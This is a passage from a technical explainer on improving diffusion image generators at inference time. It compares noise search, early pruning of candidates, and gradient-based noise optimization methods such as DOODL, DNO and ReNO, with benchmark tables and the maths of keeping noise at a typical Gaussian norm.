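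$$o' = o + \alpha\,(o - o_{\text{match}})$$

Here $o$ is the region's feature vector, $o_{\text{match}}$ is its closest match, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding this to a search that drops weak candidates partway raised HPSv2.1 from 0.334 to 0.341 and ImageReward from 1.58 to 1.60, but PickScore fell slightly. Setting $\alpha$ too high lowered average image quality. Each result also depends on the other candidates in the batch, so saving its initial noise is no longer enough to regenerate it.

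### Small models with search against large models without

Searching with a small model can take less compute than generating one image with a large model. Ma and colleagues estimate that generating an image with PixArt-Σ takes about 6% of the compute needed with FLUX.1-dev. PixArt-Σ with a short search used about 9% of FLUX.1-dev's compute and received a Gemini grade of 85.62, compared with 84.29 for FLUX.1-dev without search.

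This comparison overstates the effect of search, because PixArt-Σ already scored 84.67 without it. The effect is clearer on ImageReward, where search raised PixArt-Σ from 0.70 to 0.97, level with FLUX, although ImageReward was one of the three verifiers guiding the search. The estimate of 0.09 also seems too low. The score of 85.62 came from a search with four iterations, and four images at 0.06 each would take 0.24, which is still only about a quarter of the compute for one FLUX image.

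Search can make up for a model's smaller size only if the model is already reasonably good. Ma and colleagues also tested three sizes of SiT, a model that generates ImageNet pictures. With little compute available, the middle size with search did better than the largest without it. The smallest was so much worse that search couldn't make up the difference.

Guimarães and Perona's study shows the same limit in people's judgments of whether images matched their prompts. With their search method, Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 3.0 seconds per prompt, and 62% of its images matched. SDXL took about as long to generate a single image per prompt, and 53% of those matched. With the same search, SDXL reached 71% in 13.7 seconds, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large reached 79% with a single image in about 9 seconds.

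When a small and a large model both use search, the large one may be faster. Rawal and colleagues found that Wan 2.1 1.3B needed 300 seconds of search to reach about the same score as the 14-billion-parameter version reached in 120 to 150 seconds. The small version needs less memory, so it may still be the only option on a consumer graphics card.

### How many steps each candidate needs

A search can use fewer steps for its candidates than for the final image, because it only has to rank them. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues used 50 function evaluations for each candidate and 250 for the final image. With fewer than 50 per candidate, the search improved sooner but levelled off at a lower quality, while using more than 50 helped little. For FLUX.1-dev, they used 30 steps for both, since the model already makes good images in 30 steps.

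The best number of candidates depends on how well a short run predicts the full one. With 1,920 function evaluations, a user can generate 64 images of 30 steps, or 189 previews of 10 steps and then one full image from the best noise. If the preview's score has a correlation $\rho$ with the final score among images for the same prompt, the expected gain is $\rho$ times that of best-of-189. For normally distributed scores, that is $2.73\rho$ standard deviations, compared with 2.34 for 64 full images, so the previews are better only if $\rho$ is above 0.86. With 120 evaluations, the user can generate four full images, or nine previews and one full image, and the previews are better if $\rho$ is above 0.69. Both thresholds would be higher if the calculation included the compute needed to decode and score the additional candidates.

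Ye and colleagues tried previews with their low-frequency search. For SDXL they used four steps of a latent consistency model, a distilled version of the generator, and for flow-matching models they ran the ordinary sampler for 10 steps. On SDXL this cut the running time by about 85%, and their method still did better than the other searches using the same previews. The method uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the preview scores can be wrong as long as the order is right. The risk is that the preview and the full sampler rank the candidates differently, especially when the preview comes from a different network.

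Previews did less well in an image-editing comparison in *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (Yu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). An editing model receives an image and an instruction, and the initial noise affects whether the edit succeeds. With FLUX.1 Kontext, the overall grade was 6.10 for one image per instruction and 6.64 for best-of-32. Choosing among 32 short previews gave 6.38, about half the improvement, with 348 function evaluations instead of 896. But 348 evaluations are also enough to generate 12 complete images, and best-of-12 should keep nearly 80% of the improvement if scores are normally distributed. In this case, errors in ranking the previews probably outweighed the computation they saved.

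### Dropping weak candidates partway

A search can also judge candidates during a normal run and finish only the promising ones, so that the early steps of the winner aren't wasted. *Progressive seed pruning*, the method of Guimarães and Perona, works as follows for a budget equal to $N$ full images:

1. Start with $2N$ initial noises and denoise them for a quarter of the steps.
2. Predict the clean image from each latent, score the predictions, and keep the best $N$.
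3. At the halfway point, score again and keep the best $N/2$.
4. Finish these and return the one with the highest score.

The three stages use as much compute as generating $2N \times \tfrac14 + N \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac{N}{2} \times \tfrac12 = N$ full images. The search can therefore consider eight seeds with the same compute as best-of-4. People judged that its images matched the prompt more often than best-of-4 images did, by 3 percentage points with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and by 1 point with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. With 553 images per method, chance could explain any one of these gaps, but all three favor the search. The method still improved ImageReward at 16 times the compute of a single image.

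Dropping candidates early risks losing the best one. Yu, Song and colleagues measured how well ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and similar scorers rank unfinished images from FLUX.1-dev. After 7 of 35 steps, the scores put only about 63% of pairs in their final order, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 76% after 14 steps and 85% after 21. The scorers were trained on finished images and gave higher early scores to cartoonish ones, because flat colours and strong outlines look complete before fine detail appears.

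Yu, Song and colleagues reduced the error by fine-tuning the scorers to predict an image's final score from its unfinished version. The share of correctly ordered pairs after 7 steps rose from 63% to about 70%. With the compute needed to generate six full images, pruning alone gave an ImageReward of 1.58, versus 1.53 for the best existing method, and the fine-tuned scorers raised it to 1.82.

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports much better early predictions. Small networks given partly denoised latents predicted final ImageReward scores with a rank correlation of about 0.99 and aesthetic scores with about 0.65. However, a correlation across many prompts can be high just because some prompts are easier than others. A search needs the correct ranking of images for the same prompt, which Yu, Song and colleagues measured.

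Scoring the latent directly can also avoid the need to decode it into an image. In *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (2025), a version of CLIP adapted to noisy latents chose among six candidates using 150 denoising steps instead of 300, enough to run all six for 20 steps and finish one. Its choices matched or beat those of ordinary CLIP, but it scores only how well an image fits the prompt, so it can miss defects that appear later.

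Early pruning suits goals that depend on layout, because layout forms first. Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains for aesthetic quality, which depends more on late detail. With a well-designed preview score, though, pruning need not make images look worse. In *Keystone* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium images chosen by pruning averaged an ImageReward of 1.13, compared with 1.10 for best-of-8 using the same scorer and 0.92 for a single sample.

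Flash-BoN, Rawal and colleagues' method, also reduces the computation in the early steps. It generates drafts by stopping before the last steps, skipping some of the network's layers, and extrapolating some results from earlier steps instead of computing them. It then resumes the best draft with the full network. On FLUX.1-dev, its average GenAI-Bench score across time budgets was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for best-of-n. The advantage was smaller for counting and for attributes such as colour, which are hard to judge in a rough draft. An arbitrary combination of the three shortcuts did worse than best-of-n because the drafts were too degraded to rank.

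More candidates also require a more precise verifier. When a vision-language model graded the drafts from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the top grade, and for about 30% at least 20 drafts shared it. With these grades alone, the choice among tied drafts is arbitrary. Rawal and colleagues use the grades only to remove the weaker half, then have the model compare the remaining drafts in pairs.

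### Scoring without making the picture

With a one-step generator, decoding and scoring can take longer than generating the latent. Using a standard vision-language verifier also involves redundant work, because the decoder turns the latent into pixels and an image encoder turns the pixels back into features. Bucciarelli and colleagues' *Verifier on Hidden States* reads the generator's internal features about a third of the way through its layers and passes them to a small language model, which judges whether the image will match the prompt. This check skips the generator's remaining layers, the decoder and the image encoder.

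For SANA-Sprint, this reduced the time to generate and score a candidate from 277 to 102 milliseconds, or by 63.3%. For a complete best-of-6 search the saving was 54%, because the program still has to generate and decode the winner. At equal time, the faster verifier can choose from more candidates:

| Time per prompt | Standard verifier | Verifier on Hidden States |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4 (best of 2) | 78.1 (best of 4) |
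| 1,100 ms | 78.8 (best of 4) | 80.5 (best of 9) |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4 (best of 6) | 80.9 (best of 15) |

GenEval's own checker labeled the new verifier's training data, which may have raised its GenEval scores here. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows because each additional candidate adds less.

The ranking depends on choosing the right layer. Features from near the start of the network gave 71.3% in 1,100 milliseconds, no better than one image without search, and those from the last layer gave 76.5%. A verifier that used the finished latent also scored poorly, at 73.9% with 11 candidates, which is less than the standard verifier scored with two. Finished latents encode colour and texture well, but objects are harder to identify from them. A developer has to train the verifier separately for each generator. Its benefit is also much smaller for models that take dozens of steps, because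 decoding is a small part of their total time.

### Adaptive budgets

Generating the same number of candidates for every request wastes compute on easy ones. *From Scale to Speed* (2026) sets the budget for each image edit according to its difficulty and uses checks designed for editing to reject weak candidates early. It reports running more than twice as fast with no loss of performance.

VeriLatent, the method of Yu, Jiao and colleagues, decides how long to search as it goes:

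1. Run eight initial noises for 6 of the 28 steps.
2. Predict each finished latent and compare it with the original image's latent, region by region, to map where the edit will change the picture.
3. Have a vision-language model judge whether the marked area fits the instruction.
4. Stop once four candidates pass. Otherwise try eight more, up to a total of 32, and take the four best.
5. Finish the four and let the vision-language model choose among the results.

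Most edits needed only one round, which takes 8 × 6 + 4 × 22 = 136 function evaluations. FLUX.1 Kontext averaged 162, compared with 896 for best-of-32, and the overall grade rose from 6.64 to 7.08. Part of the improvement came from rewriting the instructions with another model, but the grade still rose to 6.82 without this. The evaluation count leaves out calls to the vision-language model, so the saving in time may be smaller than the saving in evaluations.

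The map shows where an edit will happen but not how good it will look. When Yu, Jiao and colleagues raised the maximum from 8 to 32 noises, instruction-following improved but the grade for visual quality fell from 7.72 to 7.66. Without the final choice among finished images, the overall grade dropped to 6.86. Stopping early also makes false approvals more harmful, because the search ends once four candidates pass the first check, and if all four are bad, it ends before reaching a good one.

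## Optimizing the initial noise by gradient ascent

Most verifiers are neural networks, so we can compute the gradient, which is the direction of change in the initial noise that raises the score fastest. Zero-order search has to find a good direction by trial and error. Computing the gradient is difficult because it requires backpropagating through the whole sampler.

### The gradient through the sampler

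A deterministic sampler is a chain of functions. It starts with $x_T = z$, computes $x_{t-1} = f_t(x_t)$ at each step, and ends with a clean latent $x_0$, which the decoder $D$ turns into an image. The chain rule gives the gradient of the score $r$ as a product:

$$\nabla_z\, r = J_T^\top J_{T-1}^\top \cdots J_1^\top\, J_D^\top\, \nabla_{\text{image}}\, r$$

Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian of step $t$, a matrix that gives how much each output number changes with each input, and $J_D$ is the same for the decoder. For a latent of 16,384 numbers, $J_t$ has 268 million entries. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks, works without constructing the full matrices. It starts with the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and computes its product with each matrix in turn, from right to left.

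These multiplications need the values that every layer of the network computed in the forward pass. Storing them all takes memory proportional to the number of steps. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) put the requirement at nearly a terabyte for 50 steps with the leading models of the time.

A long product is also unstable. Over 50 steps, stretching a direction by 10% per step would multiply it by 117, while shrinking it by 10% per step would leave 0.5% of it. The gradient can therefore be very large in some directions and close to zero in others, which makes it hard to choose a step size.

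Classifier guidance, an older technique, avoids the long product of Jacobians that comes from backpropagating through every sampling step. At each step, it predicts the clean image in one pass, scores the prediction, and uses the gradient of that score to adjust the current latent. But early predictions can look different from the finished image, so an adjustment that improves the prediction may not improve the final result.

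### DOODL and invertible sampling

Wallace and colleagues' method, DOODL, computes the gradient on the finished image. To save memory, it uses EDICT, a sampler that a program can run backwards exactly. EDICT carries two copies of the latent, $x$ and $y$, and updates each with a noise estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ that the network makes from the other:

$$x' = a\,x + b\,\hat\varepsilon(y), \qquad y' = a\,y + b\,\hat\varepsilon(x')$$

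It then mixes a little of each copy into the other. Undoing the mixing gives $x'$ and $y'$. A program can then recompute $\hat\varepsilon(x')$, recover $y$ from the second equation, and use $y$ to recover $x$ from the first. The backward pass can therefore rebuild every intermediate latent, so the program doesn't have to store them.

*Gradient checkpointing* is a simpler remedy. The program keeps only the latent from each sampling step, discards the network's internal values, and recomputes them one step at a time during the backward pass. Fifty latents of 16,384 numbers take about three megabytes, so the main drawback is one additional network pass per step. *DITTO* (2024), a paper on music generation, reports that DOODL's official code uses checkpointing and never runs EDICT backwards. Because EDICT needs two passes per step, this takes four times as many network calls as ordinary backpropagation.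 Running EDICT backwards would save more memory but take six times as many.

DOODL uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. After each gradient step, it averages the two copies of the noise and rescales the result to the original length. It also limits how much any single number can change and adds a small amount of random noise. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues maximized a CLIP score on two DrawBench categories with complicated or implausible prompts. The images scored about 3% higher on a separately trained CLIP model than those made with classifier guidance. On the more unusual prompts, people judged the images to match the prompt 11.3% more often than those from plain Stable Diffusion and 6% more often than those made with classifier guidance.

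The more accurate gradient helped less with aesthetics. When DOODL maximized the aesthetic score, people preferred its images in 58% of comparisons and the originals in 31%. Against classifier guidance, DOODL won 48% and lost 45% of 128 comparisons. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic predictor gives higher scores to vivid colours and contrast, which even a rough gradient can produce. DOODL was also more likely to warp the picture.

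### Why the images stay natural

If a program follows a classifier's gradient directly on the pixels, the score can rise because of faint patterns that no person would notice. Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, explain why this is less likely when the program changes the noise instead. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the complete sampler. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the noise by $\eta J^\top \nabla r$, and therefore changes the image by

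$$\delta = \eta\, J J^\top\, \nabla r$$

The matrix $JJ^\top$ determines which of the changes favoured by the verifier reach the image. For a partly denoised latent $x = \alpha x_0 + \sigma z$, many clean images $x_0$ are possible, and the network's prediction $\hat x_0$ is their average. Ben-Hamu and colleagues show that, for a perfectly trained network,

$$\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x} = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x)$$

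The covariance is large in directions where the possible images differ. $J$ combines these matrices from all the steps, so a gradient step mostly changes the image in ways that real images vary.

If images followed a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, a perfect deterministic sampler would multiply the noise by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, and a gradient step would change the image by $\eta\,\Sigma\,\nabla r$. With the power spectrum that Ye and colleagues measured in SDXL's latents, each doubling of the frequency would reduce the change by about 60%. Faint pixel patterns have very high frequencies, so the step would add very little of them to the image.

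This argument covers one very small step with an ideal network, so it doesn't limit where many steps can lead. Ben-Hamu and colleagues point out that an exact sampler can produce any image from some array $z$. That includes images no one would want, although producing them takes a very unusual $z$.

The D-Flow paper applies the method mainly to tasks with a definite target, such as filling in the missing part of a photograph. The method minimizes $\lVert H(\text{image}) - y\rVert^2$, where $H$ is the known operation that damaged the photograph and $y$ is the damaged photograph. It uses only six function evaluations per image to keep the backpropagation chain short, and it also uses gradient checkpointing. Generating a 128 × 128 pixel image still took 5 to 15 minutes, and generating an image with a large text-to-image model took up to 40 minutes.

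### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to human-preference scores with Stable Diffusion 1.5, again with checkpointing. They prove that small enough steps raise the expected score. Let $s(z)$ be the score of the image made from $z$, and suppose that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A step of size $\ell$ then satisfies

$$s\big(z + \ell\,\nabla s(z)\big) \;\ge\; s(z) + \Big(\ell - \frac{\ell^2 L}{2}\Big)\,\lVert \nabla s(z)\rVert^2$$

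The $\ell$ term is what the gain would be if the slope stayed constant, and the $\ell^2$ term is the most that curvature can reduce it. Their difference is positive whenever $\ell < 2/L$. Averaging over random starting arrays gives the theorem that each step raises the expected score until the gradient vanishes.

The gradient vanishes at a peak of the verifier's score, which may be only a local maximum. It also vanishes where a change to the image would raise the score but no small adjustment of the noise can produce that change. In practice $L$ is unknown, so the theorem doesn't give a usable step size. The proof also covers only plain gradient steps, while Tang and colleagues' experiments used Adam, which scales the step separately for each number in the noise.

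With a stochastic sampler, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) adjusts the noise added at every step as well as the initial noise. Tang and colleagues observe that the best achievable score can't be lower than with a deterministic sampler, because some choice of the noise added during sampling reproduces the deterministic result. This applies to an unrestricted search. A search that has to keep the noise in distribution may not be able to use that choice, because it has a smaller norm than typical Gaussian noise. In their experiments, optimizing all the noise raised the score faster.

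This table shows DNO's scores, with a safeguard against unusual noise. Each score comes from a separate run that maximized it, and the times are for one A800, a data-centre graphics card:

| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 s | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Best-of-n | 10 min | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| DNO | 1 min | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
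| DNO | 3 min | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | 5 min | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |

AlignProp fine-tunes the model using the same kind of gradient, and after about 12 hours it reached an aesthetic score of 8.94 and an HPSv2 score of 0.330. DNO came close in five minutes, but it has to repeat the optimization for every image.

Ten minutes is enough time to generate about 300 ordinary images. If scores are normally distributed, the best-of-n result implies a standard deviation of about 0.4, so an aesthetic score of 8.59 is about eight standard deviations above the average. Random sampling would almost never produce such an image. The aesthetic predictor was trained on few, if any, human ratings of images like these, so its scores are less reliable for them than for ordinary images.

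DNO runs faster with fewer sampling steps. With one minute per image, it reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 using 20 sampling steps, compared with 5.75 using 50, because it could make more gradient steps in that time.

### When the verifier has no gradient

Some scores aren't differentiable, such as the size of an image file after compression, and a commercial vision-language model may return only a number. The generator is still differentiable, however. Tang and colleagues therefore estimate only the verifier's part of the gradient:

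1. Generate the image $x$ from the current noise $z$.
2. Add small random perturbations to $z$ and generate $q$ more images, $x_1, \dots, x_q$.
3. Compute $\hat h = \frac{1}{q}\sum_i \big(r(x_i) - r(x)\big)(x_i - x)$, which combines the differences between the images according to how much each one raised or lowered the score.
4. Backpropagate $\hat h$ through the generator in place of the verifier's gradient.

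An alternative is to add noise to the finished image's pixels and see how the score changes. This worked poorly with the aesthetic predictor, which gives unreliable scores to grainy images. If $z$ is perturbed instead, the verifier scores only images from the generator.

To first order, the average of $\hat h$ is proportional to $JJ^\top\nabla r$, the filtered gradient from D-Flow, although Tang and colleagues describe $\hat h$ as proportional to the verifier's gradient. The resulting change to the noise still points uphill on average but favours the directions in which the generator varies most.

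In an equal-time comparison with the pixel version and a third method that treats the generator and verifier as a single black box, this method raised both compressibility and the aesthetic score fastest. Using the true gradient of the aesthetic score still took far fewer steps.

### ReNO and one-step generators

The product of Jacobians shrinks to a single step if the generator makes an image in one pass. Eyring and colleagues built ReNO on this observation, using distilled models such as SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. It works as follows:

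1. Draw a random array $z$ and set a velocity $v$ to zero.
2. Generate an image in one pass and compute the combined score $R$ = 1.0 × ImageReward + 5.0 × HPSv2 + 0.05 × PickScore + 1.0 × CLIPScore.
3. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_z\big(R + 0.01\,K(z)\big)$, where $K(z)$ falls if the array's length becomes unusual. If $g$ is longer than 0.1, shorten it to 0.1.
4. Update $v \leftarrow 0.9\,v + \eta\,g$ and then $z \leftarrow z + v$. The step size $\eta$ is 5 for images of 512 × 512 pixels and 10 for images of 1024 × 1024.
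5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 rounds, and return the image with the highest $R$ along the way.

The weights compensate for the reward models' different scales, since PickScore is usually between 20 and 30 and HPSv2 between 0.2 and 0.4. They also give ImageReward the most influence. Keeping the best image matters because a step can overshoot and lower the score.

Momentum, the $0.9\,v$ term, carries part of each step over into the next. At 512 × 512 pixels, clipping limits the first step to a distance of 0.5, but momentum can increase the length of later steps to 5. Fifty steps in the same direction could therefore move $z$ by about 200. Two independent noise arrays, each with a length of about 128, are usually about 181 apart. So clipping slows the search but doesn't keep it near the starting noise. In practice, the final image usually still resembled the first one.

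These are the GenEval scores before and after ReNO:

| Generator | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Position | Colours of two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.09 → 0.27 |
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.82 | 0.38 → 0.60 | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.33 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.20 → 0.35 |
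| HyperSDXL | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.76 → 0.90 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.21 → 0.33 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.56 |

The optimization did not use GenEval's object detector, so these gains are real improvements in matching the prompt. Position improved least in absolute terms for every generator. Best-of-n has the same weakness. The verifiers may be partly responsible, since Eyring and colleagues suspect that reward models are poor at judging relations between objects.

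For FLUX-schnell, they optimized the noise with one-step images, then used that noise to generate images in four steps. These scored 0.72, higher than the 0.68 of the much slower FLUX.1-dev. Most of the benefit of the optimized noise evidently carried over when the number of steps changed.

On an A100 graphics card, ReNO took 20 seconds per image and used 15 GB of memory with SD-Turbo, and took 50 seconds and used 39 GB with HyperSDXL. It needed this much memory because backpropagation has to store one full pass through the generator and the verifiers.

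### What each reward contributes

Eyring and colleagues also ran ReNO on SD-Turbo with one reward at a time. The first three columns are T2I-CompBench scores, and no run used the aesthetic predictor as a reward:

| Reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 5.75 |
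| PickScore | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 5.70 |

Optimizing ImageReward alone produced almost all of the improvement in matching the prompt, though ImageReward's close relationship to the benchmark's grader probably helped. Adding the other rewards mainly prevented the small loss in visual appeal that came with using ImageReward alone.

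Another test left out one reward and checked whether its score rose anyway. With SD-Turbo, the omitted score improved for 80% to 95% of images, depending on the reward. This makes it unlikely that ReNO merely exploits errors peculiar to one network. It doesn't rule out errors that the rewards share, and three of the four are based on CLIP.

Human judgments are better evidence than benchmark scores. In a study with just over 1,000 prompts, SD-Turbo with ReNO won 77% of comparisons against plain SD-Turbo and more than 60% against each of three other models, including SDXL with 50 steps. HyperSDXL with ReNO won 54% against Stable Diffusion 3 with 8 billion parameters. Raters preferred the ReNO images more strongly for their looks than for their faithfulness to the prompt, even though the benchmark gains were mostly in faithfulness.

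Eyring and colleagues also compared ReNO with DOODL on 150 prompts. When maximizing CLIPScore, DOODL took 20 minutes per image with 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1, while ReNO took 10 seconds with SD-Turbo. ReNO took 20 seconds with all four rewards. DOODL raised CLIPScore by 0.03 and ReNO by 0.12. The generators started from different scores, which may explain part of this difference, but the 120-fold difference in time is much too large for the choice of generator to matter.

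### Several starting points

Gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum. If the first image lacks one of the requested objects, small changes to the noise may not add it. In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) found such failures with ReNO and also found that best-of-n alone often produced no correct candidate. Their method draws five random noise arrays, optimizes each for 50 steps with a one-step generator, and keeps the image with the best final score.

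CARINOX also changed the rewards. The paper compared candidate scores with human ratings in each category of T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of that benchmark, and CLIPScore was never among the top three. CARINOX kept HPS and ImageReward and added DA Score and VQA Score, which both come from asking a vision-language model questions about the image. It clips each reward's gradient separately before adding them, so a reward with steep gradients can't dominate.

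People then rated images for 200 prompts on how well they matched. These are the averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Generator | No optimization | ReNO | CARINOX rewards, one start | CARINOX, five starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The new rewards and the additional starts each raised the ratings. Five starts take five times as much compute as one, but running a single start for five times as many steps would have gained little, because benchmark scores levelled off after about 50 steps. The scores also levelled off at about five starts.

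Kasaei and colleagues chose the rewards using ratings from the same benchmark that supplied the prompts, which may have helped their method, CARINOX. A second benchmark, HRS, which covers creativity, style, object size and written text, avoids this problem. On HRS, SD-Turbo's average score rose from 0.28 to 0.35 with ReNO and to 0.46 with CARINOX.

### Are gradients worth their cost?

Ma and colleagues compared gradient ascent with zero-order search on ImageNet, using a many-step generator and an image classifier as the verifier. They used checkpointing, rescaled the noise after each step, and counted each gradient iteration as three times the compute of generating an image. Gradient ascent improved faster at first, but it had no significant advantage as compute increased, and it needed more memory.

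This is compatible with the earlier calculation that a gradient step gains over 100 times as much as a zero-order step of the same length, because that calculation holds only for very short steps. Over longer distances the gradient changes direction, so the optimizer has to keep recomputing it. Ma and colleagues also chose the gradient step size to match the zero-order steps, and a better-tuned optimizer with momentum might have done better. They expect gradients to be more useful for precise goals, such as editing an image or filling in a missing part.

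DNO's large lead over best-of-n suggests the opposite, but its table reports only the score that each method maximized. The results for one-step generators are stronger evidence because they include other measures. With the same rewards on SD-Turbo, Kasaei and colleagues' selection-only version averaged 0.47 on T2I-CompBench++, and gradient ascent from one start averaged 0.55. At Ma and colleagues' rate of three generated images per gradient step, 50 steps take as much compute as generating 150 images, so a fair comparison would let best-of-n choose from about 150.

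### Gradient-free updates for few-step models

Work in 2026 has returned to gradient-free methods, now with one-step generators, so each trial takes little compute. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, argue that a gradient can reflect local quirks of the networks that are unrelated to image quality. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning, gives a similar reason for comparing pairs of slightly different images instead of using the reward's gradient.

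Kim and colleagues' method, ZeNO, makes $N$ perturbed copies of the current noise, $z_i = \sqrt{0.99}\,z + 0.1\,\varepsilon_i$, and scores their images. It then combines all the perturbations:

$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar r)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. Perturbations that raised the score count positively and those that lowered it count negatively. The program moves $z$ along $u$, adds a little fresh noise, and rescales the array to its normal length.

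Ordinary zero-order search uses only the best neighbour, while $u$ combines all $N$ trials. For short steps in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle with the gradient is about $e_N/\sqrt d$ for the best neighbour's direction, as before, and about $\sqrt{N/d}$ for $u$. With 16 trials and 16,384 dimensions, these cosines are 0.014 and 0.031, so combining the trials more than doubles the progress of a step of the same length. Both directions are still almost perpendicular to the gradient.

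The fresh noise also turns the procedure into approximate random sampling that favours high scores, so the search can leave a minor peak. In a two-dimensional test with three clusters of images, an ideal sampler would have chosen the best cluster 67% of the time. ZeNO chose it 70% of the time. Gradient updates chose it 38% of the time, because they tended to lead to the nearest cluster. Random perturbations work more easily in two dimensions than in thousands, so this test can't show how well ZeNO works in the larger spaces. On real generators, Kim and colleagues report that ZeNO matches or exceeds gradient methods. It also worked for generating protein structures, where the score comes from a series of programs with no usable gradient.

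*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) points out that the main drawback of this approach is having to generate and score another set of images to estimate a direction each time the noise changes. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) avoids repeating this work for each image by training a separate network once to turn random noise into high-scoring noise.

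## Keeping optimized noise in distribution

Gradient ascent can move the initial noise anywhere, but the generator was trained to produce images only from Gaussian noise. Tang and colleagues showed the effect of other inputs using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "black duck". Ordinary noise gave a normal picture, an array of zeros gave nothing recognizable, and an array that repeated one piece of noise four times gave a poor picture.

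The zero array fails even though the Gaussian density is highest at zero. The region near zero has so little volume, compared with the region further out, that a random draw practically never lands there.

### The length of a Gaussian array

The density of a Gaussian array $z$ of $d$ numbers is proportional to $e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}$, so it depends only on the array's length (or *norm*) $r = \lVert z\rVert$. The arrays of length $r$ form a sphere whose surface area grows as $r^{d-1}$. Multiplying the two gives the distribution of the length, known as the chi distribution:

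$$p(r) \propto r^{d-1}\,e^{-r^2/2}$$

Its logarithm, leaving out a constant, is the quantity that ReNO adds to its rewards:

$$K(z) = (d-1)\log\lVert z\rVert - \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

The derivative of the log-density with respect to the length $r$ is $(d-1)/r - r$, which is zero at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$. The second derivative there is −2, so near its peak the distribution is approximately normal, with variance ½ and standard deviation 0.71 regardless of how large $d$ is.

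The latent of an early Stable Diffusion model has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so the typical length is 128 and nearly all draws fall between 126 and 130. For an array of length 120,

$$K(120) - K(128) = 16{,}383\,\log\tfrac{120}{128} + \frac{128^2-120^2}{2} \approx -1{,}057 + 992 = -65$$

The unit is the nat, which uses the natural logarithm, so a length of 120 is $e^{65}$, or about $10^{28}$, times less likely than a length of 128, although it is only 6% shorter.

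In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023), Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues proposed using this likelihood to guide changes to the noise. When they stretched or shrank a noise array without changing its direction, Stable Diffusion's images got worse as the array's length moved away from 128 in either direction, as measured by FID and by how often a classifier recognized the subject. ReNO later adopted $K$ with a weight of 0.01, which makes it a loose constraint. ReNO limits the whole gradient to 0.1, and $K$ adds a gradient of 0.02 at length 127 and 0.17 at length 120.

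The likelihood also explains why people can't blend noise arrays by averaging them. The average of $n$ independent arrays has variance $1/n$, so its length is $128/\sqrt n$. For two arrays, the length is about 90.5, and its log-likelihood is roughly 1,580 nats lower than that of 128.

Samuel and colleagues measured the damage using photographs from 50 ImageNet categories. They ran the deterministic sampler backwards to find a noise array for each photograph, then combined 3 to 25 of these arrays into one and generated a new image from it. A classifier recognized the category in 0% of the images made from plain averages. Rescaling the average to the right length raised this to 28%. Their own method, which reached 67%, looks for a central array with short paths to all the others, where a path counts as longer if it passes through arrays of unlikely length.

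The 28% suggests that length was not the only problem. If the arrays had been independent Gaussian draws, their rescaled average would have been an ordinary Gaussian draw too. Arrays recovered from photographs probably share some structure, which averaging strengthens.

Optimization can also fail to fix a bad starting array. Samuel and colleagues used the combined arrays as starting points for SeedSelect, an earlier method that optimizes noise until the image resembles a few reference photographs. The right category appeared in 91% of images when SeedSelect started from random noise, 82% when it started from a rescaled average, and none when it started from a plain average.

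### The right length with the wrong pattern

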